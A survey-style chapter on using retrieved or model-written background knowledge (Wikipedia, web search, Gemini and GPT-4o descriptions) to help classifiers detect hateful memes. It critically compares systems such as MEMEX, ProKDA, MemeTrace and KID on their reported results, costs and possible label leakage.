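An encyclopedia can explain a reference that doesn't appear in any stored meme, but only if the detector searches for the right thing. The detector has to write a query, choose the useful passages from the results, and condense them for a classifier. It can lose the relevant fact at any of these steps.

### Writing the query

The simplest query is the caption, but this fails for the Anne Frank meme because the caption doesn't name her. The table shows three possible queries and the articles each would probably return. These examples are illustrative, because Hee and colleagues gave their annotators names to look up but did not test any queries.

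| Query | Source of the words | Likely articles | What the detector learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "smell of gas oven" | Caption | Gas stoves, gas leaks, the odorant in household gas | The caption is about safety in the kitchen |
| "Anne Frank" | Picture | Her biography | She hid from the Nazis and died in Bergen-Belsen |
| "Anne Frank Holocaust gas chambers" | Picture and caption | The Holocaust, extermination camps | The Nazis murdered Jews with gas, which explains the caption |

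The second query needs a name for the face, which reverse image search can supply. The query's result is accurate but doesn't explain the gas. The third query succeeds because it connects the person in the picture with the subject of the caption.

However, the word "Holocaust" does not appear in the meme, so the model must already associate Anne Frank with the genocide, as in the search for similar memes. Without that association, it could only combine the words it has, as in "Anne Frank oven gas", and rely on the search engine to find a page that connects them. Search should therefore help most when a model can identify a name but has no information about it, for example because the person became famous after the model's training ended.

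### Picking out the sentences that explain a meme

A good query can still return too much text. In *MEMEX*, Sharma, S and colleagues (2023) collected background documents averaging 250 sentences for memes about politics, history and entertainment. They cut each document to a short passage and trained a model to mark the sentences that explain the meme. For a meme about the Ottoman sultan Osman II, the useful sentence is the one about his own infantry imprisoning and strangling him, not the one about what happened to his ear.

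Sharma and colleagues' dataset has about 3,400 memes. Two professional lexicographers chose the explanatory sentences, and their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 after several rounds of discussion. Wikipedia supplied 76.7 percent of the passages. The rest came from sources such as Quora, Britannica and newspapers, because Wikipedia sometimes had no suitable article or had one that didn't explain the joke. The researchers had chosen topics with good Wikipedia coverage, so Wikipedia probably lacks a useful passage more often for slang and recent memes.

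The paper's system, MIME, produces an embedding of the meme from its picture and text, and adds common-sense associations from ConceptNet. It then processes the sentences in order, using the meme's embedding to pick out the relevant details, and estimates the probability that each sentence helps explain the meme. An exact match in the table means that a model selected the same sentences as the annotators.

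| Model | F1 | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the meme's picture | 0.698 | 45.0 |
| Uses only the meme's text | 0.764 | 48.5 |
| MMBT, the best existing model that uses both | 0.772 | 50.5 |
| MIME | 0.812 | 58.5 |

On the 200 test memes, MIME gets 16 more exact matches than MMBT. The picture-only model does surprisingly well without the caption, which suggests that some passages contain a sentence that is easy to pick whatever the meme is about.

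A common mistake is to choose a sentence because it repeats a word from the meme. For a meme about the naval captain John Paul Jones and the British Isles, MMBT chose the sentence that introduces him by name, while MIME correctly chose the one about his actions in British waters. MIME made the same mistake on a meme about Napoleon, where it followed the caption and partly ignored the picture. On the Anne Frank meme, this mistake would produce the opening line of her biography.

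These results cover only one part of the search, because people had already found a relevant passage for every meme. MIME doesn't predict whether a meme is hateful, and Sharma and colleagues excluded cartoons and memes without text. *BanglaMemeEvidence* (2026) extends the task to 2,917 Bengali memes and scores sentences for relevance, but it also starts from a related document.

### How ProKDA uses Wikipedia

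ProKDA, the system in *Learn Before You Judge*, includes all three steps and ends with a verdict. It searches Wikipedia only while preparing the training data. Two *agents*, copies of GPT-4o with different instructions, write the background.

1. The query agent receives a training meme, its text, its correct label and the group under attack. It writes one or two short queries in the style of Wikipedia titles. Its instructions tell it not to simply repeat the caption or the name of the group.
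2. The system retrieves text from Wikipedia with these queries.
3. The answer agent receives the same information and the Wikipedia text. It explains what the caption conveys, what the picture conveys, and how they work together. It should use the Wikipedia text only where it is relevant.
4. In the first training stage, a smaller vision-language model learns to produce the label and the three explanations when given the meme.
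5. In the second stage, the model learns to answer only whether the meme is hateful.
6. In the third stage, the model trains further on the memes about which it is least confident.

The system measures confidence as the larger of the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". For the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the developers set the limit at 0.6. A training meme with a 0.55 probability of being hateful would enter the third stage, while one at 0.92 would not.

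The third stage uses *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the better answer is the correct label and the worse answer is the opposite label:

loss = −log σ( β × ( log( p(correct) / r(correct) ) − log( p(wrong) / r(wrong) ) ) )

In this formula, p is the model's current probability for an answer, r is the probability from a fixed reference copy of the model, and β controls the strength of the preference. If training raises the probability of the correct label from 0.55 to 0.80 and lowers that of the wrong label from 0.45 to 0.20, the difference between the two logarithms rises from 0 to 1.19 and the loss falls. This stage adds no background text.

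### What the training stages contributed

The developers tested combinations of the three stages on Hateful Memes with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The figures are weighted F1 out of 100.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.12 | 60.42 |
| Background only | 68.39 | 74.61 |
| Labels only | 71.18 | 75.22 |
| Background, then labels | 76.09 | 81.79 |
| Labels, then low-confidence memes | 75.87 | 80.31 |
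| All three stages | 80.20 | 83.44 |

Training the larger model on background before training it on labels raised its score by 6.57 points. The gain fell to 3.13 points when a third stage, further training on difficult memes, was included. With that stage included, background training raised accuracy from 80.4 to 83.5 percent, or 31 more correct answers on 1,000 memes. Further training on difficult memes could therefore provide about half of the initial gain without any background. The smaller model kept more of its gain, which fell from 4.91 points to 4.33.

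The full system also beat label training on two other collections, raising weighted F1 from 78.37 to 83.08 on MAMI and from 77.72 to 80.28 on PrideMM. The developers tested the separate stages only on Hateful Memes, so these gains could come from either the background or the third stage.

Training on the background first also exposed the model to the labels more often. The first-stage text includes the correct label, and each stage goes through its training data three times, so the model trained in both stages processed each meme and its label six times, compared with three for the model trained only on labels. Some of the 6.57 points may have come from this extra exposure.

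The same background text can raise or lower the score, depending on the format of the training. When the seven-billion-parameter model learned to write the background and then the label in a single answer, its weighted F1 on Hateful Memes was 71.04, below the 75.22 from training on labels alone. The developers conclude that learning to explain and learning to classify interfere with each other when a model does both at once.

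As with PatMD's stored explanations, some of the benefit may come from GPT-4o's own knowledge rather than from Wikipedia, and none of these experiments separates the two. Training the detector on explanations that GPT-4o wrote without Wikipedia would help to separate them, but the developers don't report the accuracy of a detector trained this way.

### Agents that already have the answer

Both agents receive the correct label and target, and the query agent is instructed to look for background on the "hateful implication of the meme". For the Anne Frank meme, this would point the agent towards antisemitism and the Holocaust. If the same portrait had a caption about keeping a diary, the label would be harmless and the agent might search for the history of her diary instead. The two background texts would then differ because of the label as well as the caption.

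The correct answers don't leak into the test scores, because the finished detector receives only the meme and a question. But the background may teach the model both historical facts and which verdict goes with which kind of meme. For example, describing a caption as mocking the victims of the Holocaust already means applying the rule against mocking hate crimes. Verified background that contains facts but no verdict would make it easier to tell the two effects apart.

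This search also can't be run unchanged on a new meme, because it uses the label, which the detector has to predict. The finished ProKDA model doesn't search at all and can use only what it learned in training. Its results are therefore evidence for a way of training a detector, and don't show whether searching would help with a person or event the model has never encountered. When Brook and Markov added Wikipedia text while classifying MAMI memes, macro-F1 fell slightly.

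### The quality of the background and the remaining errors

ProKDA's developers compared its background with explanations that GPT-4o wrote directly from the meme and its human labels. They used 100 hateful memes, with the human explanations from HatReD as the reference. Two language models and two master's students chose which text was more informative and which agreed better with the reference. The language models preferred ProKDA's text in more than 80 percent of cases on both criteria, and the students' choices followed the same pattern.

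Wikipedia may have helped, but the two methods also differed in format. ProKDA's text had to cover the caption, the picture and their combination, which would make it more complete even without a search. The evaluators did not check each claim against its source. They also read no background for harmless memes, which make up 5,450 of the 8,500 training memes, so they would have missed any irrelevant or misleading background an agent added to those.

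The trained model explained new hateful memes better. Three master's students rated the soundness of its explanations at 2.14 out of 5 before training, 3.51 after the background stage and 3.67 after all three stages. Part of this increase may come from more accurate classification, because a model that classifies a hateful meme as harmless can hardly give a sound explanation of why it is hateful.

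The developers attribute the remaining errors mainly to memes whose target or hostility is hard to recognise. They discuss three:

- An absurd sentence about a potato, which they interpret as mocking the person in the picture for an intellectual disability.
- A picture of a goat with a sexual caption, which they interpret as degrading men.
- Two people making vegetable soup, where "vegetable" is an insult for disabled people and the model failed to recognise that the people in the picture had a disability.

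A better encyclopedia would probably not fix the first two errors. Searching for the potato sentence would return articles about potatoes, colours or the alphabet. The goat meme's label depends on accepting that the joke attacks men as a group, which people could reasonably dispute. The third requires knowing an insult and correctly recognising the people in the picture. *ExPO-HM* also failed on the potato meme, explaining it as a joke about somebody liking the letter P. Three selected examples can't show how common each kind of error is.

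### Searching the live web before deciding

A search at the time of the decision could find news missing from both the training data and Wikipedia. Controlled tests of this on hateful memes are scarce. In *MemeTrace*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a live search that produces a report on a meme's origin, meaning and possible risks, but their results don't include accuracy on memes labelled hateful or harmless.

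MemeTrace first compares the meme with 21,305 stored entries from Know Your Meme. If these don't explain it, the system runs a reverse image search and reads the five most promising pages. It then searches the web. If it has found little so far, it builds a query from the meme's two most prominent elements, preferably names. If it has part of the explanation, GPT-4o writes a query for what is still missing. GPT-4o also summarizes the results, with citations. The system repeats the search until it judges the evidence sufficient or reaches a limit, normally five rounds.

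One test meme shows a penguin discussing tariffs with Donald Trump in the Oval Office. MemeTrace found that Trump had announced a tariff in April 2025 on the Heard and McDonald Islands, which have penguins but no human inhabitants. Without a search, GPT-4o only paraphrased the dialogue.

Shao and colleagues tested MemeTrace on 100 memes, both classic formats and recent ones about events such as the 2024 US election. Three experts from the research team, who did not know which system had written each report, rated the reports out of 5. MemeTrace averaged 4.84, compared with 4.13 for GPT-4o alone. For the correctness of the section on safety risks, MemeTrace scored 4.67 and GPT-4o scored 4.40.

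They also removed parts of the system in a test on 20 memes.

| Version | Whole report | Correctness of the safety section |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 3.96 | 4.18 |
| MemeTrace | 4.85 | 4.60 |
| Without web search | 4.23 | 3.98 |
| Without reverse image search | 4.32 | 4.13 |
| Without stored Know Your Meme entries | 4.39 | 4.10 |

Removing the web search caused the largest drop in both columns. But with any one of the three sources missing, the safety section scored lower than the one GPT-4o wrote with no outside information. Incomplete evidence may have misled the model, or the differences may be noise, since the sample was small and the raters disagreed much more about the reduced versions than about the full system.

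Two outside annotators later rated reports on the same 20 memes. GPT-4o alone scored 3.96, GPT-4o with its built-in web search scored 4.59, and MemeTrace scored 4.79. The built-in search provided about three quarters of the total improvement, and MemeTrace's more elaborate procedure provided the rest.

A better report doesn't necessarily change the decision. One meme refers to a fatal 2025 road accident in Florida in which the driver was an immigrant from India. MemeTrace identified the accident and the driver, while GPT-4o alone mostly described the headline and the cartoon characters. Both marked the meme as sarcastic and sensitive. MemeTrace added disinformation, GPT-4o added trolling, and neither marked it hateful. Across all of MemeTrace's reports, the most common risk was disinformation, at 44 percent, so the ratings of the safety section are weak evidence about hate detection.

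### Cost and delay

MemeTrace costs about 12.6 US cents and takes 111 seconds per meme. It makes an average of 11.5 calls to a language model and 3.9 to search services. Checking a million memes would cost about $126,000 and would take about three and a half years if done one at a time. A platform could check many memes in parallel, but it would still have to leave each one online or delay posting it for nearly two minutes.

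Searching a local store is much faster. Three simplified versions of *MemeLogos* (2026), which retrieves similar memes or general rules about harm, took between 0.17 and 0.42 seconds to retrieve information and make a prediction. The comparison is rough, because MemeTrace also writes a long report and runs on different hardware. Most of MemeTrace's delay and model costs come from its repeated reasoning, so a faster search engine alone would not help much.

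Shao and colleagues suggest using the system only when a detector that needs fewer resources is uncertain. This would save resources but could miss the memes that most need a search. If the detector classifies the Anne Frank caption as a joke about cooking, it may rate the meme harmless with high confidence, and the system would then never look up Anne Frank.

### Misleading pages and pages that repeat the hate

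Web pages can be wrong, and some are written to mislead. MemeTrace uses GPT-4o to score how useful each page is as evidence, and it favours websites whose earlier pages scored well. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this can't fully keep out low-quality sites designed to rank highly in search results, or text hidden in a page to manipulate the model. They have not tested the system against deliberate attacks.

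A forum post by the people who spread a meme may be the best evidence of what they mean by it, but a poor source of facts about the group they attack. Holocaust deniers, for example, have long claimed that Anne Frank's diary is a forgery. If a search for a meme about the diary returned one of their pages, the detector might treat the claim as fact and overlook the attack. It could also label a respectful tribute to Anne Frank hateful because hostile pages use the same portrait of her.

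Limiting the search to Wikipedia reduces the first danger more than the second. An article about an antisemitic myth has to describe the myth to refute it, and a classifier that responds to individual words may treat that description as part of the meme. It would help if the summary included who makes the claim and whether the article presents it as true. For example, "Holocaust deniers falsely claim that the diary is a forgery" is much safer to give the classifier than a list of keywords from the same page.

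Live search also makes older test collections unreliable, because researchers have published many of the memes with their labels and explanations. A search for the Anne Frank caption could return the paper by Hee and colleagues, which prints the meme and explains why it is hateful. The detector would then get the right answer without working out the reference. A fair test has to block such pages or use new memes about people and events the web already covers.

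## Having a language model write the background

A large vision-language model can often explain a meme without a search query or articles to sort through. Its training data probably included many pages about Anne Frank, for example, so a detector can prompt it for the background of a meme about her. Several recent systems pass the model's answer to a smaller classifier.

### What changes when a model replaces the search

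Brook and Markov gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the tweet about visas for foreign workers, which the entity linker had connected to card games. Gemini wrote that Donald Trump's properties had hired foreign workers on temporary visas, and that critics thought this clashed with his talk about American jobs. Its answer drew on the whole sentence rather than the one word the linker had matched. Gemini could also explain memes that contain no names. For the meme of the woman leaning over a car engine, it stated the stereotype behind the joke.

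The main drawback of model-written background is that it has no source for a moderator to check, whereas a retrieved passage comes from a Wikipedia article they can open. Wrong answers also read as smoothly as right ones. Gemini's mistaken explanation of the Bill Cosby meme was so specific that a moderator who didn't recognise him would have had no reason to doubt it.

A model's knowledge also stops when its training ends, and nobody can correct a wrong fact in it by editing an entry. Lin and colleagues warned in 2024 that knowledge drawn from language models "may exhibit variation and bias", so their system has models argue both sides.

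People can still check the text by hand, but their ratings so far are mixed. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports that annotators gave GPT-4o's explanations of memes about 4 out of 5 on qualities such as faithfulness and clarity. Raters for *ExPO-HM*, who had a human explanation for reference, gave lower scores to the smaller model trained in that paper. Its explanations averaged 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, where 2 means that a moderator could use the text only after major edits.

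### One classifier with different backgrounds

To test whether generated background improves detection, Brook and Markov kept the classifier fixed and changed only what they added to each post. They represented each MAMI meme as its words and a one-sentence description of its picture. SBERT, a sentence-embedding model, encoded this text, and a small neural network classified the meme. They ran the same test on Latent Hatred, the collection of tweets from hate groups. The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over ten runs.

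| Background | Memes: misogynous or not | Memes: type of misogyny | Tweets: hateful or not | Tweets: type of hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia text from entity linking | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| ConceptNet | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Written by Gemini, best method | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| None; Gemini judges the post itself | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

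Background written by Gemini raised the classifier's score on misogynous memes by six points, while the two kinds of lookup changed it by one point at most. But Gemini scored slightly higher than that classifier when Brook and Markov asked it directly whether the meme was misogynous. In this test, then, a platform that needs only a yes or no would gain nothing from having Gemini write background for another classifier.

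Some of the six-point gain probably came from Gemini's access to the meme itself rather than from outside knowledge. Gemini received the actual meme when it wrote the background. The classifier's only other information about the picture was one sentence, which Brook and Markov had told Gemini to write without considering the caption. The background could therefore add visual details and explain how the picture and the caption fit together. The gain was only three points on tweets, which have no picture to misread.

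The results for each type of misogyny raise another doubt. These are F1 scores for the same classifier.

| Type | No background | Gemini's background | Gemini judges directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaming | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Stereotype | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Objectification | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Violence | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

With the background added, the score for violence improved most and the score for stereotypes stayed the same. This is surprising because a meme seldom states the stereotype it relies on, so background should help most there. Gemini's own verdicts also beat the original classifier by the widest margin on violence and were worse only on stereotypes. Four categories are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are consistent with the background conveying Gemini's opinion of the meme as well as facts.

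The results on tweets count against the simplest version of that explanation. Gemini's own verdicts on the tweets were worse than the classifier's, yet its background improved the classifier, so the background must have contained something more useful than an implied verdict.

### Four ways to add the text

Brook and Markov also tried four methods of combining the background with the post.

- Append and embed: put the background after the post and compute one embedding of the whole.
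- Embed and concatenate: compute separate embeddings of the post and the background, then give the classifier both lists of numbers side by side.
- Context-Embed: turn the background into a single vector, place it before the words of the post inside the embedding model, and let the remaining layers process them together.
- LLM Enhance: ask Gemini to rewrite the post with the background worked into it.

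| Method | Memes: misogynous or not | Tweets: hateful or not |
|---|---|---|
| Append and embed | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Embed and concatenate | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Context-Embed | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| LLM Enhance | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Keeping the original text and the background summary separate worked best on both collections. On tweets, the two methods that mixed them most thoroughly scored lower than the classifier without background. Tweets averaged 17 tokens (words or parts of words) and Gemini's summaries averaged 78, so a joint embedding may mostly represent the summary. On memes, however, the four methods differed little, and each scored at least four points higher than using no background.

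### Errors caused by the background

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph* that language models miss toxic text because they lack specialised knowledge, and wrongly flag harmless text because they are too sensitive to toxic language. If so, adding background should mainly reduce the misses. In Brook and Markov's test, adding background also caused new errors of both kinds. Among about 2,200 test memes, the classifier with separate embeddings missed 68 misogynous memes that it had caught without background, and wrongly flagged 63 harmless ones that it had passed.

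A net gain of six points on that many memes is about 130 more correct answers. Since the background spoiled 131 answers, it must have corrected roughly 260, about twice as many.

The Cosby meme is one of the 68 misses. Gemini's separate description of the picture, a smiling woman holding a mug while a man drinks from one, was adequate, but the wrong name in the background hid the allusion to the accusations against Cosby. The classifier had been correct without the background, when it had no name at all. That answer probably came from the wording or from similar memes in the training data, so it doesn't show that the classifier understood the reference.

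Accurate background can also cause errors. One tweet in Latent Hatred warns about what becoming a "groyper" does to a person's life. Groypers are members of a white nationalist movement in the United States. Gemini explained this correctly and added that the tweet probably refers to the consequences of joining. The classifier labelled the tweet harmless without this background and hateful with it. A paragraph about white supremacists uses much the same vocabulary whether the tweet's author admires them or warns against them.

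The same happened with a meme from MAMI that uses historical paintings to show different things that empower women. Gemini described it as support for women's choices, and the classifier flagged it as misogynous. Brook and Markov suggest that words such as "feminism" and "empowerment" often occur in sarcastic memes in this collection.

The classifier also erred in the opposite direction when it stopped detecting a short tweet that endorsed killing the members of a religion, even though Gemini's text included the fact that many definitions count such calls as hate speech. Brook and Markov think a long, explanatory passage can make a hateful post look descriptive. The classifier had enough facts in all three cases.

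### KID and facts beside each reference

Li and colleagues place the background more precisely. Their detector, KID, gets its knowledge from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which acts as a teacher for a smaller model.

1. Gemini writes a description of the meme. After a person, object or expression that needs explaining, it inserts a short piece of background in brackets.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the smaller model, receives the picture, the caption and this description.
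3. During fine-tuning, it learns to write a sentence containing the label. At the same time, a small network attached to it learns to output a probability for each label. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.
4. For a new meme, a model of similar ability to the teacher writes the description first. The small network's probabilities then decide the label.

ProKDA, the system in *Learn Before You Judge*, uses looked-up background only during training, while KID calls a large model for every new meme, which adds delay and cost.

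The paper's most useful comparison is with a control that keeps Gemini's description but removes the inserted facts. The table gives AUROC for Hateful Memes and MAMI and F1 for the other two datasets, all out of 100.

| Task | No description | Description only | Description with facts | Gemini alone, with a few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 91.10 | 90.80 | 93.24 | 88.37 |
| MAMI, misogynous or not | 92.00 | 91.19 | 97.20 | 83.77 |
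| ToxiCN MM, harmful or not | 81.86 | 81.56 | 84.46 | 73.63 |
| BanglaAbuseMeme, abusive or not | 70.13 | 71.11 | 89.94 | 80.36 |

The description alone made almost no difference. Qwen receives the picture directly, so a description can add little new information. The gain here must therefore come from the inserted text, which removes one of the doubts about Brook and Markov's result. On Hateful Memes, the facts raised AUROC by 2.44 points and accuracy from 83.40 to 85.35 percent, or about 20 more memes classified correctly out of 1,000 in the test. Li and colleagues also compared KID with the version without a description over three training runs, and found that chance variation between runs was unlikely to explain the improvement (p = 0.012 on Hateful Memes).

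Other parts of KID contributed as much or more. Adding the small network to ordinary fine-tuning had already raised AUROC on Hateful Memes from 86.30 to 91.10, twice the gain from the facts. On the types of harm in ToxiCN MM, Li and colleagues report that KID scores 19.67 points higher than Lu and colleagues' detector, which also uses model-written background. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen, with no added facts, accounts for 12 of those points. Inserting the facts adds about three points over using the description alone.

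### Where to put the facts

Li and colleagues tested putting the same kind of facts directly after each reference or in a list at the end of the description. The scores are macro-F1 on the four tasks that require identifying a target or a type of harm.

| Task | Description only | Facts listed at the end | Facts beside each reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme, target | 63.70 | 62.83 | 65.50 |
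| MAMI, type of misogyny | 74.54 | 76.45 | 79.60 |
| ToxiCN MM, type of harm | 78.76 | 78.92 | 81.84 |
| BanglaAbuseMeme, target | 74.02 | 73.26 | 76.82 |

Li and colleagues stress the gap of about three points between the two positions, but the comparison with the first column is more striking. Listing the facts at the end changed the score by less than a point on three of the four tasks, and twice it made the result worse. The right facts did little to help the model unless each was placed next to the thing it explained.

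This result is compatible with Brook and Markov's, whose worst methods mixed the background into the post. KID inserts facts only into Gemini's description and passes the original caption separately. The classifiers also differ, since SBERT compresses a whole passage into one embedding, while Qwen can relate individual words to one another. For the Anne Frank meme, a developer following both papers would leave the caption unchanged and write "a portrait of Anne Frank [a Jewish girl who died in a Nazi concentration camp]" in the description.

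### How many facts to add

More background can make the result worse even if every fact is correct. Li and colleagues varied the number of pieces of background from zero to five. The table uses AUROC for the first two tasks and F1 for the rest.

| Task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 90.80 | 92.63 | **93.24** | 92.39 | 91.74 | 90.93 |
| MAMI, misogynous or not | 91.19 | 95.80 | 96.43 | **97.20** | 96.80 | 96.39 |
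| ToxiCN MM, harmful or not | 82.55 | **84.46** | 83.46 | 82.55 | 82.84 | 84.07 |
| BanglaAbuseMeme, abusive or not | 71.11 | 89.64 | **89.94** | 88.93 | 88.36 | 88.39 |
| HarMeme, target | 54.46 | 57.34 | 60.41 | 55.55 | 57.59 | **61.37** |
| MAMI, type of misogyny | 74.54 | 78.53 | **79.60** | 79.21 | 78.97 | 77.10 |
| ToxiCN MM, type of harm | 78.76 | 80.73 | **81.84** | 80.29 | 79.51 | 79.41 |
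| BanglaAbuseMeme, target | 74.02 | 75.51 | **76.82** | 76.13 | 75.67 | 73.61 |

Performance peaks at two facts on five of the eight tasks. On Hateful Memes, the first fact brings three quarters of the total gain, but almost all of the gain disappears with five facts. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to noise from irrelevant information. That is plausible, because a meme usually depends on one or two references, and any further facts must describe something incidental.

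The scores change less regularly with the number of facts than their summary suggests. The score for harmful memes in ToxiCN MM falls after one fact and rises again at five, and the score for HarMeme is highest with five. The headline scores also use the best number of facts for each task, such as three for misogyny. If Li and colleagues chose these numbers by looking at the test results, the headline scores are slightly too high. With two facts for every task, the misogyny score would be 96.43 instead of 97.20.

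### Two sets of results for HarMeme

The paper's results for HarMeme are inconsistent. In the main results, the version with a description and no facts has a macro-F1 of 63.70, but in the experiment on the number of facts, what should be the same version scores 54.46. Adding two facts improved the score by either 1.8 points (from 63.70 to the headline score of 65.50) or about six (from 54.46 to 60.41), depending on which results are right. The best score in the second experiment is lower than the main table's score without facts.

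The HarMeme test set has only 124 memes, so each one changes accuracy by 0.8 points, and separate training runs could differ noticeably. A difference of nine points is still large, and Li and colleagues don't comment on it. The HarMeme results therefore provide little evidence about the value of added facts, and the comparison of positions on that task is weak for the same reason. The zero-fact scores for harmful memes in ToxiCN MM also differ between the two sets of results, but by only one point, and the scores for the other six tasks match.

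### The jump on Bengali memes

Adding one fact per meme raised F1 on abusive Bengali memes from 71.11 to 89.64. Accuracy rose from 76.12 to 90.17 percent, or about 57 more correct classifications among the 405 test memes. No other task in the paper had nearly as large a gain.

Li and colleagues think that the facts supply cultural context that Qwen lacks. Their example mocks people from West Bengal, using a regional stereotype that they are stingy. According to the caption, they ring and hang up to avoid paying for a call, even on Jio, a phone network known for free calls. Someone who knows neither the stereotype nor the network would miss the point. A model of Qwen's size has probably had little training on Bengali.

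However, poor Bengali can't be the whole explanation. The example description already states that the meme mocks this group before Gemini inserts any facts, and descriptions without facts improved the score by only one point. The gain on the second Bengali task is also hard to reconcile with a cultural explanation. Knowledge about regional groups should be at least as useful there, because the model has to say who or what the meme attacks, but one fact improved that score by only 1.5 points and two by 2.8.

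The first task is to decide whether a meme is abusive. The second is only to identify the target of a meme that the answer format already treats as hateful. If Gemini's text implies that a meme is or isn't abusive, that would help a great deal on the first task and hardly at all on the second. In the example, the inserted text describes the name used for the group as derogatory and the caption as reinforcing a negative stereotype, which is useful information but also comes close to stating the answer.

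Gemini was also better than Qwen at classifying these memes. With a few labelled examples it scored 80.36 on its own, nine points more than Qwen with a description. KID scored 89.94, higher than either, so its smaller model isn't just copying Gemini's answers. It may be combining them with what it learned from 3,233 labelled training memes, which can improve results if the two models make different mistakes.

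### Whether the teacher receives the labels

The results would be worthless if the text for the test memes came from a model that had the correct labels. The abstract of the KID paper invites this worry by describing the method as "label-constrained" and mentioning chains that link evidence, knowledge and labels. The method section points the other way. In its formula for the description,

description = Teacher(image, caption)

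the teacher's input contains no label. For new memes, Li and colleagues state that this step involves no classification decision. They do not print the prompt, so the paper leaves open whether the training descriptions followed a different procedure.

If Gemini had the labels only for the training memes, the test scores would probably suffer, because Qwen would learn to trust hints in the descriptions that became less reliable at test time. The best available evidence, the formula, suggests that Gemini didn't have the labels. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* does supply them openly. It gives GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each meme's hateful-or-not label and an explanation before they list the meme's propaganda techniques and justify the list.

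Even without labels, a teacher such as Gemini 2.5 Flash can judge whether a meme is hateful, and nothing in the formula prevents that judgement from influencing the description.

### Descriptions from a weaker model

Tzelepi and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge*, used a much less capable model, the early open vision-language model MiniGPT-4, to generate ten descriptions of each meme and ten emotions it might provoke. They encoded these with CLIP, averaged the embeddings, and passed them to a small classifier along with the embeddings of the picture and caption.

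They also asked MiniGPT-4 to classify the training memes. It misclassified 36 percent of the COVID-19 memes in HarMeme (1,089 of 3,013) and 38 percent of the memes in PrideMM (1,540 of 4,017). The system treats the misclassified memes as hard examples. During training, an extra loss pulls each hard example towards the nearest easier meme with the same label and pushes it away from the nearest meme with the opposite label. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. LongCLIP is a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts.

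| Input to the classifier | HarMeme, CLIP | HarMeme, LongCLIP | PrideMM, CLIP | PrideMM, LongCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and caption | 84.63 | 85.59 | 75.21 | 76.06 |
| With descriptions | 85.25 | 86.05 | 75.51 | 75.38 |
| With emotions | 85.31 | 85.99 | 75.59 | 76.02 |
| With both | 85.65 | 86.21 | 75.89 | 75.47 |
| With both, and extra training on hard examples | 86.33 | 87.23 | 76.31 | 75.89 |
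| Picture and caption, with the extra training only | 85.20 | 86.16 | 75.76 | 76.48 |

The generated text raised accuracy by one point on HarMeme with CLIP, or three to four of the 354 test memes, but lowered it on PrideMM with LongCLIP. Tzelepi and Mezaris attribute the difference to caption length. CLIP cuts off text after 77 tokens, and 489 memes in PrideMM have longer captions, compared with 64 in HarMeme. MiniGPT-4's descriptions often repeat the caption in shorter form, so they could restore words that CLIP had cut off. LongCLIP keeps those words, which makes the descriptions redundant.

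In that case the added text helped the classifier interpret the meme. Most of the printed descriptions contain no outside knowledge. For a photograph of a protester with a sign, they mention the sign, the mask and the protective suit. But the emotions are already a kind of assessment. MiniGPT-4 listed anger, outrage and disgust for that meme, which annotators had labelled somewhat harmful, and pride, hope or confidence for two harmless memes about transgender people.

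### Training the smaller model to explain

A detector could avoid the extra call by learning to write the explanation itself, but this can interfere with its main task. *MemeIntel* (2025) reports that training a model on labels and explanations together often makes its classifications worse, so it trains the model in stages. The same problem arose in developing ProKDA, which uses a similar remedy. The benefit is modest even with more elaborate training. *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes* combines explanations from a larger model with reinforcement learning that rewards both correct labels and good explanations, and reports that accuracy and F1 improved by about one percent on Hateful Memes.

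These explanations are even more likely to contain a judgement than KID's descriptions, because their purpose is to justify a label.

### Knowledge or a second opinion

The larger model's text often mixes information with an opinion about the meme, sometimes in the same sentence.

| Subject | What the larger model's text supplies | How close it comes to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Corona beer with a pun on the virus | The name of the company that makes the beer | Not close; the detector still has to work out who is under attack |
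| A woman looking at a car engine | The joke rests on a sexist stereotype about women and kitchens | Close, since "stereotype" is one of MAMI's labels |
| Smiling women in a kitchen, with a caption about their habitat | The caption activates a stereotype and is a dehumanising metaphor | Very close; it applies a rule about dehumanising speech |
| A cat that helps lay the table while a mother cooks | The meme is a light-hearted observation about domestic roles | Very close, in favour of "harmless" |

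The first and third examples are from KID, and the other two are from Brook and Markov. Only the beer example is a plain fact. Brook and Markov tried to prevent this mixing by telling Gemini to stick to the facts and leaving hate speech out of the prompt. But they also asked for any "implicit meaning or sarcasm", and it is hard to explain the implicit meaning of an insult without revealing that it is one.

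This matters less to a platform that only wants fewer errors. It can use Gemini's opinion if that improves the detector and reflects a definition of hate similar to the platform's own. If the definitions differ, the opinion may mislead the detector, but the facts remain useful. For example, the brewer's name would help under both the Facebook definition and HarMeme's broader one, even though the two give the Corona meme different labels.

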